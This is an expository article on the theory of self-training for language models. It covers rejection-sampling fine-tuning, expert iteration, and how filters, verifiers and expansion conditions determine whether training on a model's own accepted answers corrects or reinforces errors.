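# Self-training theory applied to rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration

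## Training a model on its own selected answers

Self-training methods train a model on targets it produced itself. Engineers first used them to extend small sets of labelled examples. For instance, a classifier trained on a few hundred labelled images predicts labels for thousands more, then trains on those predictions. Developers of large language models now do something similar with whole written solutions. The model answers many questions, a procedure removes the answers that look wrong, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset.

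A recent example is *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model of 7 billion parameters to shorten proofs written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check mechanically. Language models that write Lean proofs tend to produce correct but bloated ones. Seed-Prover, for example, used 4,357 lines for one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Suitable pairs of long and short proofs were scarce, so the researchers had the model make its own, starting from 145,000 proofs that another model had written. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean checked them. The researchers took the shortest version that Lean accepted and kept it for training only if it was at most 0.8 times as long as the proof it replaced. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and began the next round from the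 shortened proofs.

On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the starting model cut proofs by 17.6% on average in a single attempt. After one, two and three rounds, the figure was 33.4%, 45.1% and 49.0%. On PutnamBench, whose proofs are about four times as long as those in the training set, it rose only from 3.9% to 8.2%. With the best of 32 attempts, the starting model already reached 56.2% on miniF2F, more than the trained model manages in one. After two rounds of the loop, Gu and colleagues also tried online reinforcement learning, which updates the model continually from a numerical reward. That raised the single-attempt figure on miniF2F to 63.6%, but the best of 32 attempts on PutnamBench reached only 21.1%, compared with 26.3% for the loop alone. They attribute the difference to a collapse in the diversity of the model's attempts.

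### The general loop

Without the details of Lean and proof length, the procedure is this:

1. Take a model and a set of questions.
2. Sample one or more answers to each question from the model.
3. Apply a filter, which assigns each question x and answer y a value r(x, y) of 1 (keep) or 0 (discard).
4. Fine-tune on the kept pairs, adjusting the parameters to make the kept answers more probable. In symbols, minimise the sum of −log p(y | x) over those pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y.
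5. Stop, or go back to step 2 with the new model.

A *filter* is any rule that decides which sampled answers enter the training set. A *verifier* is a filter that uses information from outside the model, such as a reference answer, unit tests or a proof checker. The *acceptance rate* of a question is the probability that a sampled answer to it passes the filter, or a(x) = Σ p(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all possible answers y. If the acceptance rate is 1%, the chance that none of four samples passes is about 96%, and the chance that none of a hundred passes is about 37%.

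One pass through steps 1 to 4 is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. Repeating the cycle, sampling from the newly trained model each time, is *expert iteration*. The starting weights for the fine-tuning in step 4 are a separate choice. Gu and colleagues continued from the latest model, while several of the methods below restart from the original one in every round.

Self-training here means training a model on labels or answers from itself or an earlier version of itself. The literature uses "rejection fine-tuning" more loosely, so the term can cover procedures that are not self-training. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), for instance, defines it with samples from a teacher model such as GPT-4, so a stronger model supplies knowledge that the trained model lacked.

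### Two lines of descent

The older line of work begins in signal detection. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. If a teacher supplies the right decisions, the machine converges to the optimal detector with probability one. If the machine learns from its own output instead, it does not converge to the optimal detector however much data it receives, although Scudder found that it performs almost as well in any practical case.

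Thirty years later, Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied a loop of this kind to words with two meanings. To distinguish "plant" the organism from "plant" the factory, Yarowsky collected occurrences of the word in a large body of text, labelled those near "life" as the first sense and those near "manufacturing" as the second, and left the rest unlabelled. A classifier trained on these seeds learned further clues, such as "animal" or "equipment" nearby. It then labelled the remaining occurrences whose probability passed a threshold. Yarowsky added these to the training set and repeated the cycle until the unlabelled set stopped changing. Accuracy in Yarowsky's tests exceeded 96%.

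However, Yarowsky's method benefited from a word's tendency to keep one meaning throughout a document. Yarowsky could therefore extend the majority label in a document to the word's unlabelled occurrences, or correct a stray label that disagreed with the others. This correction comes from the structure of the data, so a loop that uses only the classifier's confidence in each separate example lacks it.

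*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) introduced the word *pseudo-label* for the class to which a neural network gives the highest probability. Lee then trained the network on these classes "as if they were true labels". More generally, a pseudo-label is any model-predicted label used as a training target as though it were true. Trained on 600 labelled images of handwritten digits, Lee's network misclassified 8.57% of the test images. Adding pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images reduced this to 5.03%. Lee set no confidence threshold, so every unlabelled image got a pseudo-label, which was recomputed at each update of the weights. The pseudo-labels contributed nothing to the training loss at first and gradually more as training went on.

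Most versions of self-training select which examples to label. In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe a loop in which the classifier labels only the examples it is most confident about and leaves the others for later rounds. They hold that selection is essential, because a classifier that labels everything in the first round and retrains will perform the same as before. Lee's result seems to conflict with this claim. The difference is probably that Lee's labels kept changing during training and the network trained with random parts switched off, so it was never just copying a fixed set of its own outputs.

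The second line begins with board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite edges of a board. A neural network, the apprentice, picks moves quickly. A tree search, the expert, is slower but finds better moves by simulating thousands of continuations from a position. The network is trained to imitate the search, then guides it towards promising moves, and the stronger search provides new moves to imitate. In one test, a search guided by such a network won 97% of its games against the same search without one.

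In expert iteration for Hex, the expert is a search that improves on the apprentice network's moves instead of filtering its finished answers. The outside information comes from the rules of Hex, which determine the winner of each simulated game. Anthony and colleagues point out that the expert's strength limits how strong the apprentice can become in a given round. A language model that samples its own answers has no separate expert, so the filter alone must make the training answers better than the model's usual ones.

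In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) cite expert iteration as their inspiration and treat a comparison with the known answer as the expert's feedback. They had questions with answers but almost no worked reasoning, so they had a 6-billion-parameter model write reasoning followed by an answer. They kept the reasoning when the answer was right, fine-tuned the original model on everything kept, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch. They found that progress stalls because questions the model cannot solve add nothing to the training set. To address this, they used *rationalization*, in which they added the correct answer to the prompt, had the model write reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the model reached 72.5%, close to the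 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned models on human solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then sampled 100 new solutions per question. They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Training the original pretrained model on the human and sampled solutions together raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), even though an average of 88.7 of its 100 samples were correct, against 53.3 for the smaller model. Its correct samples contained only 2.78 distinct solutions on average, against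 5.25 for the smaller model, so a high acceptance rate may only mean that the model already knows the material.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran several rounds with larger models and called the method ReST-EM. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting possible explanations of the data and refitting the model to them. In ReST-EM, filtering is the first step and fine-tuning is the second. They took 32 samples for each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 for each programming task in APPS, where they used unit tests to check the programs. They kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they fine-tuned the original model in every round. When they continued from the latest model instead, results on APPS were similar,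 but performance transferred much less well to a separate programming benchmark.

Test accuracy on MATH rose by about six percentage points for both sizes of model. Repeated rounds helped more than extra sampling, as the larger model reached 41.9% after a third round but only 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. On APPS, a second round made test results worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH. They also compared training on the model's correct solutions with training on human ones, using one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions, and found that the model's own solutions improved it more.

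### How the two vocabularies correspond

The two literatures describe much the same loop in different words.

| Self-training of a classifier | Fine-tuning on generated solutions |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled example | Question |
| Predicted label | Sampled solution |
| Pseudo-label | Accepted solution, used as a training target |
| Confidence threshold | Filter |
| Abstention (the example stays unlabelled) | Unsolved question (no sample passes) |
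| Labelled seed examples | Human solutions, or worked examples in the prompt |

The correspondence with pseudo-labelling is loose in ways that will matter. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) extends the term pseudo-label to several neighbouring fields, but its formal definition still assumes a fixed list of classes. Solutions don't come from a fixed list, and one question can have many correct solutions. Some questions also come with labels. In STaR, the final answer is known and only the reasoning is missing, which leaves far less room for error than a classifier has with an unlabelled image.

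Abstention also works differently with a verifier. A classifier with a confidence threshold abstains on examples where it is unsure, but it trains on its confident mistakes. With a verifier, a question may have no accepted answer because the model is confident and wrong.

### Filters ranked by outside information

How much a filter can correct depends on what it adds to the model's own judgement. A proof checker adds the most, because it tests every step and needs no answer key. It can also provide feedback for repairing failed proofs. In its version of expert iteration, *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) returns failed proofs to the model with Lean's error messages, then trains it on the repairs that Lean accepts. Unit tests add somewhat less, because they check a program only on the inputs that someone thought to include.

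Comparing a solution with a reference answer checks only its last line. On a question with five options, a blind guess passes one time in five, along with whatever reasoning accompanies it. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) reports that, on a set of logic problems where guesses often succeed, training on all reasoning that ended in the right answer brought no meaningful improvement. When a logic tool guided the model's deductions, accuracy rose from 72% to 80% after one round, though some lucky guesses still got through. Rationalization worsens the problem because the model is given the answer before it writes the argument. In preliminary trials, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

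A learned judge, a model trained to score answers, comes next. It contributes whatever information was in its training data, along with its own errors. A majority vote, which keeps the most common final answer among several samples, uses only the model's own output. The model's probability for a single answer, which Yarowsky's threshold and Lee's labels rely on, comes last.

A stricter filter does not necessarily rank higher, because a threshold on the model's own probability can reject nearly everything and still add no outside information. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies too heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased. They also cite work on a snowball effect, in which wrong pseudo-labels lead to more wrong pseudo-labels in later rounds. Yet Yarowsky's classifier and Lee's network both improved under filters near the bottom of the ranking, even though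 their targets surely included some wrong labels. This raises the question of when such a loop removes a model's initial errors and when it strengthens them.

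## What one round of filtering does to the model

One round of filtering is simplest to analyse if we assume unlimited samples for every question and a model flexible enough to fit the accepted samples perfectly. A short formula then describes the new model exactly.

### The ideal update

Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log p(y | x) over the accepted answers. Take a single question x, and let q be the distribution of accepted answers to it. The average then equals the entropy of q plus KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model p is from q and is zero only when they agree. Training cannot change the entropy of q, so the best fit is p = q. Since q is just the old model's distribution with the rejected answers removed, the update is:

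p_new(y | x) = p(y | x) r(x, y) / a(x)

The probability of an accepted answer is its old probability divided by the acceptance rate, and the probability of a rejected answer is zero.

Suppose a model can give four solutions to a question. Two are correct, and the two wrong ones have different final answers. A correct verifier accepts only the correct solutions, which make up 15% of samples, so filtering divides their probabilities by 0.15. A majority filter accepts only one of the wrong solutions, because its final answer is the most common.

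| Solution | Before | After a correct verifier | After a majority filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correct, second | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Wrong, first | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, second | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A second round changes nothing in either case, because the acceptance rate is already 1. For a given filter, the fixed points of the update are the distributions that put all their probability on accepted answers.

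The first correct solution remains twice as probable as the second, because the filter accepts both. An answer with zero probability stays at zero. If the model never gives an acceptable answer, the formula would divide by zero, and in practice the question drops out of the training set. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) similarly proves that, in reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no gradient away from it.

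Of all distributions containing only accepted answers, the filtered distribution q is also the closest to the old model p in KL divergence, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) show in *RL's Razor*. The divergence KL(q ‖ p) is −log a(x), or about 1.9 in the example. They use this result to explain why models trained on their own samples forget fewer of their other skills. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers to science questions, drawing new samples as the model changed. It kept its earlier skills about as well as under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method that also learns from wrong answers. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's correct answers caused more forgetting.

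The formula still works when acceptance depends partly on chance, if r(x, y) is the probability that answer y passes, but progress can then be very slow. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the model starts by choosing them equally often, one exact round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Each round multiplies the odds of the better action by about 1.02, so the model needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated exact rounds converge to the best behaviour possible using the actions the initial model sometimes takes.

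### Filtering as expectation-maximisation

Under the ideal update, one round of filtering and fine-tuning is exactly one iteration of expectation-maximisation, the algorithm that gave ReST-EM its name. The observed event is that an answer passed the filter, and the hidden variable is which solution the model wrote. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each solution, given that it passed, is the filtered distribution q, so filtering is the expectation step. Fine-tuning then refits the model to q, which is the maximisation step. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses this correspondence to prove that the objective never falls.

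The proof is short. For any accepted answer, p(y | x) equals a(x) times the probability of y among accepted answers. Take the logarithm of this for the old and new models, average both over q, and subtract:

log a_new(x) − log a(x) = [average of log p_new(y | x) − average of log p(y | x)] + KL(q ‖ p_new given acceptance)

The bracketed term is the improvement in fit to the accepted answers, and the divergence is never negative. The acceptance rate therefore cannot fall if the new model fits the accepted answers at least as well as the old one did, even if the fit is imperfect. With many questions, the fit may improve on some and worsen on others, but if the equally weighted average fit improves, the average of log a(x) cannot fall.

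The guarantee covers only how often the filter accepts the model's outputs, even if the filter accepts wrong answers. In the majority example, agreement with the majority label rises from 60% to 100% while accuracy falls from 15% to zero.

### How the weighting of questions sets the objective

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest maximises the average acceptance rate. Its policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises this average fastest. For one question:

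∇a(x) = Σ r(x, y) ∇p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log p(y | x) = a(x) × (average of ∇log p(y | x) over q)

Fine-tuning on accepted answers first moves the model in the direction given by the average on the right. For a single question, fine-tuning and a policy gradient method therefore start in the same direction and differ only in step size. They then diverge because fine-tuning continues towards the old model's accepted answers, while a policy gradient method samples new answers. Russo treats REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, as the special case of this loop that collects new samples after every step.

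With several questions, the factor a(x) determines how much weight each one gets in training. Suppose an easy question has an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a hard one has a rate of 0.1. If developers sample both equally often and keep every accepted solution, the easy question supplies nine times as much training data. If they sample each question up to four times and keep one accepted solution, the ratio is about three to one. If they sample until each question has the same number of accepted solutions, both supply the same amount.

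| Accepted solutions used for training | Weight of a question | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, pooled | a(x) | Average of a(x) |
| One per question, from k samples | 1 − (1 − a(x))^k | Between the other two |
| The same number for every question | 1 | Average of log a(x) |

The earlier proof covers the last row. For pooled data, the proof multiplies the identity by a(x) before averaging. Since log z is at most z − 1, the rise in a(x) is at least a(x) times the rise in log a(x), so the average acceptance rate cannot fall either. ReST-EM keeps at most ten solutions per problem, which gives a weighting between the extremes.

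Researchers disagree about how much this choice matters. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the objectives for several algorithms, including GRPO, which approximately maximises the arcsine of the square root of a(x). They see no reason to prefer any of them to the plain average. For a sufficiently flexible model, all these objectives have the same optimum, an acceptance rate of 1 on every question, although the path to it may differ.

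Experiments suggest the path can matter a great deal. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the weighting in the middle row, which approaches the logarithmic objective as the number of samples grows. On a maze task, a small model trained this way with 4 samples per maze did better than one trained on the plain average with 128. On GSM8K, the plain average and GRPO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes through the data, but the new method overtook them after about 30. These were reinforcement learning runs, so they don't show how large the effect of the weighting would be in a few rounds of fine-tuning.

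### Where the improvement comes from

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) discusses the objection that the data-processing inequality seems to rule out self-improvement. This basic result in information theory states that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. A model's samples come from its parameters, so training on them should not add any knowledge of the world that the parameters lacked.

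A verifier adds its verdicts to the training input. When it compares an answer with a reference, the verdict depends on the reference as well as on the model's parameters, so the inequality does not prevent the new model from containing more information than the old one. Each verdict carries little information, at most about 0.61 bits if 15% of samples pass.

A proof checker such as Lean also adds information, though less obviously. Lean applies fixed rules, so anyone who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power could predict every verdict and would learn nothing from it. But a real model cannot reliably check a long proof itself, so the verdict gives it the result of a computation it could not reliably do.

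Huang and colleagues also attribute the improvement from self-training to computation when there is no outside verifier. It is easy to calculate the probability a model gives to a particular answer, but finding the model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case and may require an enormous search. Training can store the results of such a search in the parameters, making good answers easier to produce without adding information about the world.

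This is possible because the inequality limits information, and accuracy can rise without new information. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and spreads its other responses across many wrong answers. Training on the majority answer can raise its accuracy to 100%, although anyone could already have found that answer by sampling the old model repeatedly. In the four-solution example, the same procedure reduced accuracy to zero. Without outside information, training can improve accuracy only where the model already favours the right answer.

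### Stable models and correct models

A self-training loop can converge to the wrong answer. The theory of performative prediction, which concerns models that influence the data they later learn from, has terms for this. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts a default, which makes a default more likely.

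Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. *Repeated risk minimisation* means retraining the model on these data, then repeating the process with the new model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if its loss on the data it produces is at least as low as any other model's loss on the data that model would produce.

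A coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction illustrates the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. With one choice of parameters, retraining settles on a stable model that predicts a 75% chance of heads in one situation, and the coin does land heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, while the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its predictions are less accurate, but they make the coin less random, so its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188).

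In self-training, D(θ) is the distribution of accepted answers from the current model, and the loss is −log p(y | x). The model that gives the two correct solutions with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33 is stable but not performatively optimal, because a model that always gave the first correct solution would predict its own accepted answers perfectly and have a loss of zero. Under the majority filter, a model that always gives the wrong answer also has a loss of zero, so it is both stable and performatively optimal. Neither property implies correctness, since both compare the model only with data it helped to produce, so correctness has to come from the filter.

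Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. The stable model is then unique, as Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. These conditions cannot all hold for the loop considered here, because any division of probability between the two correct solutions is stable. The final model therefore depends on the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, for a simple class of models, exact rounds lead to the model closest to the starting one among the representable models that give only accepted answers. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally belong to this class.

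*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a language model trained in each round on a mixture of real text and its own unfiltered output. Under ideal fitting, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by a tenth per round if 90% of the data come from the model. If all of the data come from the model, it does not change, so every model is stable without a filter. This agrees with Amini and colleagues' view that selection is essential.

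### Why the ideal update proves too much

Under the ideal update, a model that solved each problem once in a billion attempts would solve all of them every time after one round with a correct verifier. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* that this is inconsistent with practice. For instance, the larger model of Singh and colleagues still failed on most MATH test problems after three rounds. The idealisation must therefore leave out the obstacles that limit self-training in practice.

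Coverage is a practical limit on filtering. The formula requires only that correct answers have nonzero probability, but a developer has to sample them. If the acceptance rate is one in a million, the first accepted sample takes a million attempts on average. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) argues that this makes common implementations a poor approximation of the expectation step. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no variant of the algorithm can make progress.

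Even on a question the model can solve, a finite sample may contain only one of the two correct solutions. A perfect fit to that sample gives that solution all the probability and the other none. Errors also carry over from round to round. Gao and colleagues divide the error in a retrained model into the sampling error of the latest round and the effect of earlier errors on that round's data. In their experiments, confidence regions that ignored the effect of earlier errors could miss the stable model far more often than their stated error rate.

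Real training also fits its target imperfectly. Russo proves that, for text generation, the success rate falls short of the ideal by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess loss summed over the whole solution. Even an average excess of 0.001 per token adds up to Δ = 0.5 over 500 tokens, which allows a shortfall of up to 50 percentage points.

The formula does not describe generalisation to other questions. A lookup table could satisfy it by storing the accepted solutions to the training questions, without changing its answers to any others. Developers usually want the model to solve new problems, so they depend on how training on one question changes the answers to others.

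Under a perfect fit, the model reproduces every wrong answer that the filter accepts, and later rounds with the same filter cannot remove these errors. A model that cannot fit each question separately might instead override a wrong pseudo-label if the correct labels on similar examples contradict it. Accepted errors can therefore be corrected only through an imperfect fit, which the ideal update assumes does not occur.

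## Expansion: when training on partly wrong labels corrects them

A classifier trained only on another classifier's predictions can become more accurate than the one that made them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, trained a network to sort computer-generated images into ten categories, such as dogs, cars and boats. It classified 93.74% of the validation images correctly. They then used it to label 100,000 new images and trained another network on those labels. The second network reached 95.69%, although it had no true labels for the new images. The network that supplies the labels is often called the *teacher* or *pseudo-labeller*, and the one that learns from them is the *student*.

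About 6% of the pseudo-labels were probably wrong, and nothing in the training set showed which ones. A student that fitted every label perfectly would have reproduced every mistake, as in the ideal update. Wei and colleagues prevented a perfect fit by adding a penalty for predictions that change when an image changes slightly. The student then cannot fit every pseudo-label, and their theory gives conditions under which the labels it fails to fit are mostly wrong.

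### Neighbourhoods, expansion and separation

The theory starts from changes that should not affect an example's class, such as cropping a photograph. For an example x, B(x) is the set of points within a small distance r of some changed version of x. If there are no such changes, B(x) is a ball of radius r around x. Two examples x and x′ are *neighbours* if B(x) and B(x′) overlap. The *neighbourhood* N(V) of a set V consists of V and the neighbours of its members.

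Let P_i be the distribution of examples in class i. It has *(a, c)-expansion* if every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a satisfies:

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1}

Under expansion, no small group is cut off from the rest of its class. For instance, if photographs of dogs have (0.1, 6)-expansion, any group that makes up 2% of them has a neighbourhood that covers at least 12% of them.

A classifier G is *consistent* at x if it gives every point in B(x) the same label as x. Its *consistency loss* R(G) is the probability that it is inconsistent at a random example. *Separation* means that the true labelling has a consistency loss of at most μ, a small number called the separation error. If μ is zero, examples from different classes are never neighbours. A larger r gives each example more neighbours in its own class, which helps expansion, but a very large r also makes examples from different classes neighbours.

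Wei and colleagues illustrate this with classes that follow Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in every direction. They set r to half a standard deviation, so neighbours are at most one standard deviation apart. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the sets of a given probability with the smallest neighbourhoods are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it is enough to check those. Moving the boundary outwards by one standard deviation enlarges a half-space with 50% of the class to 84%, and one with 1% to about 9%. The class therefore has (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. With r three times as large, a half-space with 16% of the class grows to about 98%, which gives (0.16, 6)-expansion.

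### Why training examples need not be neighbours

In d = 10,000 dimensions, neighbours in the original Gaussian example are at most 0.01 apart, but two random members of the same class are typically about 1.41 apart. A training set of any realistic size would contain no neighbouring pairs. The centres of two classes can also be as close as roughly √(log d / d) times a constant, which is about 0.03 without the constant. Examples from different classes are then hardly further apart than examples from the same class, so grouping the training examples by distance would fail.

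The theorem requires expansion only in the population, which includes every example the distribution could produce. Chains of these possible examples fill the gaps between the training examples. The student never trains on the intermediate examples, but we can test its consistency at any training example without a second one, by changing the example slightly and checking whether the student's label changes.

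Consistency must then carry over to unseen examples, which requires some restriction on the student. Wei and colleagues prove a bound for neural networks whose predictions withstand small disturbances to every layer. Its error term grows with the size of the weights and shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples. If a network can separate the classes with a large enough margin of this kind, the number of unlabelled examples needed is polynomial in the dimension. Earlier methods that placed no such restriction on the classifier needed exponentially many.

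### The theorem and its conditions

Let e be the pseudo-labeller's error rate and D(G) the fraction of examples on which G disagrees with the pseudo-labels. The student minimises a weighted sum of disagreement and inconsistency:

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × D(G) + 2c/(c − 1) × R(G)

Wei and colleagues prove that any classifier that minimises this sum over the whole population satisfies:

error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × e + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

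Besides separation, the theorem requires the pseudo-labeller to be wrong on less than a third of every class. If ā is the largest share it gets wrong in any class, every set no larger than ā must also expand by a factor greater than 3. The c in these formulas is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/ā.

Suppose 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, c is 6 and the separation error is 0.1%. The student's error is then at most 0.4 × 10% + 2.4 × 0.1%, or about 4.2%. Two Gaussian classes with the larger r meet these conditions if their centres are a little over nine standard deviations apart.

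| c | Bound on the student's error (10% wrong labels, separation error 0.1%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 2.4% |

At c = 3, the guaranteed gain vanishes. With 10% wrong labels in each class, c cannot exceed 10, so the bound cannot fall below 2.4% at this separation error, however well connected the classes are. A separation error of 2.5% also cancels the guaranteed gain at c = 6.

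Training rarely finds an exact minimum, but a related result applies to every classifier and bounds its error by the weighted sum above minus e. At c = 6, a student that disagrees with 12% of the pseudo-labels and is inconsistent on 1% of examples has an error of at most 1.4 × 12% + 2.4 × 1% − 10%, or 9.2%. The same inequality explains why copying the pseudo-labeller is a poor solution. A perfect copy has no disagreement and an error of 10%, so it must be inconsistent on at least 8.3% of examples. Its weighted sum is therefore at least 20%, compared with about 14.2% for the true labelling.

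### Why wrong regions do not survive

The proof is easiest to follow when both the student and the true labelling are consistent everywhere. The true labelling disagrees with the pseudo-labels only where they are wrong, which is a fraction e of the population. The best student cannot disagree with the pseudo-labels on more than a fraction e, because the true labelling would then have a lower weighted sum.

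Suppose e is 10%, c is 6, and the student and the pseudo-labeller are both wrong on a set V containing 3% of the population, whether or not they give the same wrong labels.

1. Two neighbours share a point that is a slight variation of both. A consistent student gives both of them the same label as that point, so it also mislabels all the neighbours of V in the same class.
2. By expansion, V and these neighbours make up at least 18% of the population. At most 10% of the population has wrong pseudo-labels, so the student contradicts correct pseudo-labels on at least 8%.
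3. On the remaining 7% with wrong pseudo-labels, the student is right and therefore disagrees with the pseudo-labels there too.
4. The student's total disagreement is at least 15%, more than the 10% of the true labelling, so this student cannot be the best one.

In general, the disagreement is at least c · P(V) − e on the correct pseudo-labels, plus e − P(V) on the wrong ones. The total disagreement is therefore at least (c − 1) · P(V). Since it cannot exceed e, P(V) is at most e/(c − 1), or 2% in the example.

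The student may also make new mistakes where the pseudo-labels were right. These add to its disagreement with the pseudo-labels, which is already e − P(V) from the wrong labels it corrected. The total disagreement cannot exceed e, so the new mistakes have probability at most P(V). Old and new mistakes together therefore have probability at most 2e/(c − 1), which is the theorem's bound when μ is zero. The full proof adds the term with μ to allow for inconsistent examples, which can break the links between neighbours.

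### Evidence from images

Wei and colleagues used computer-generated images partly because a generator let them search for neighbours outside any fixed dataset. Starting from 2,000 images, they adjusted the generator's input to find a similar image that the pseudo-labeller misclassified. For 20% of the images, they found one within a distance equivalent to an average change of 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Misclassified images made up only about 6.3% of the generator's distribution, so their neighbourhood was about 3.2 times as large.

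This is only just above the required factor of 3, and it covers only one set, while the theorem requires every subset of that set to expand as well. But the search was approximate and may have missed some neighbours. The corrections themselves are better evidence for the mechanism. The student correctly classified 67% of the misclassified neighbours that were not almost identical to their starting image, and it did better on those closer to their starting image.

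They also tested the parts of the method separately on six pairs of datasets. In each pair, they trained the pseudo-labeller on labelled images from the first dataset and the student on unlabelled images from the second. The table gives accuracy on the second.

| Datasets | Pseudo-labeller | Pseudo-labels only | Pseudo-labels and consistency | Consistency without pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
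| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 20.6% |
| Handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 28.9% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 83.2% |
| Synthetic digits to house numbers | 86.3% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 83.6% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 42.8% |
| Objects (STL-10 to CIFAR-10) | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.6% |

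The runs in the last column kept the labelled images from the first dataset and added a term that favours confident predictions. Each figure is the best accuracy reached during a single training run, so small differences mean little. Consistency helped substantially in several cases, but pseudo-labels alone raised accuracy in all six. A likely explanation is that ordinary training already tends to produce functions that change little between similar images. Accuracy also rose in three cases where the pseudo-labeller was wrong on more than a third of all images, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for an improvement but not necessary.

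### Origins in co-training

The idea of expansion comes from work on *co-training*. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) proposed this method for examples with two separate descriptions, or views. For a web page, one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of links to it. A classifier trained on a few labelled links might learn that "my advisor" usually links to a faculty member's home page. It can then label the pages that other such links point to. A second classifier, for page text, learns from those labels and supplies new ones to the first.

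Blum and Mitchell represent the data as a graph in which each possible value of a view is a node and each example is an edge between its two views. They assume that either view is enough to determine the label, so all examples in a connected part of the graph must have the same label, and one true label is enough to label them all. Yarowsky's method can be represented the same way, with documents as one kind of node and the words around "plant" as the other. If the two views of every example are identical, nothing connects different examples, and the unlabelled data may provide no useful information.

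They also prove a much stronger result for views that are independent given the label. The mistakes of a classifier that uses only one view then act as random noise for a learner that uses the other, and many learning algorithms can average out random noise. Co-training can therefore improve an only slightly useful classifier to arbitrarily high accuracy. Blum and Mitchell suggest that such a strong conclusion makes the independence assumption less plausible.

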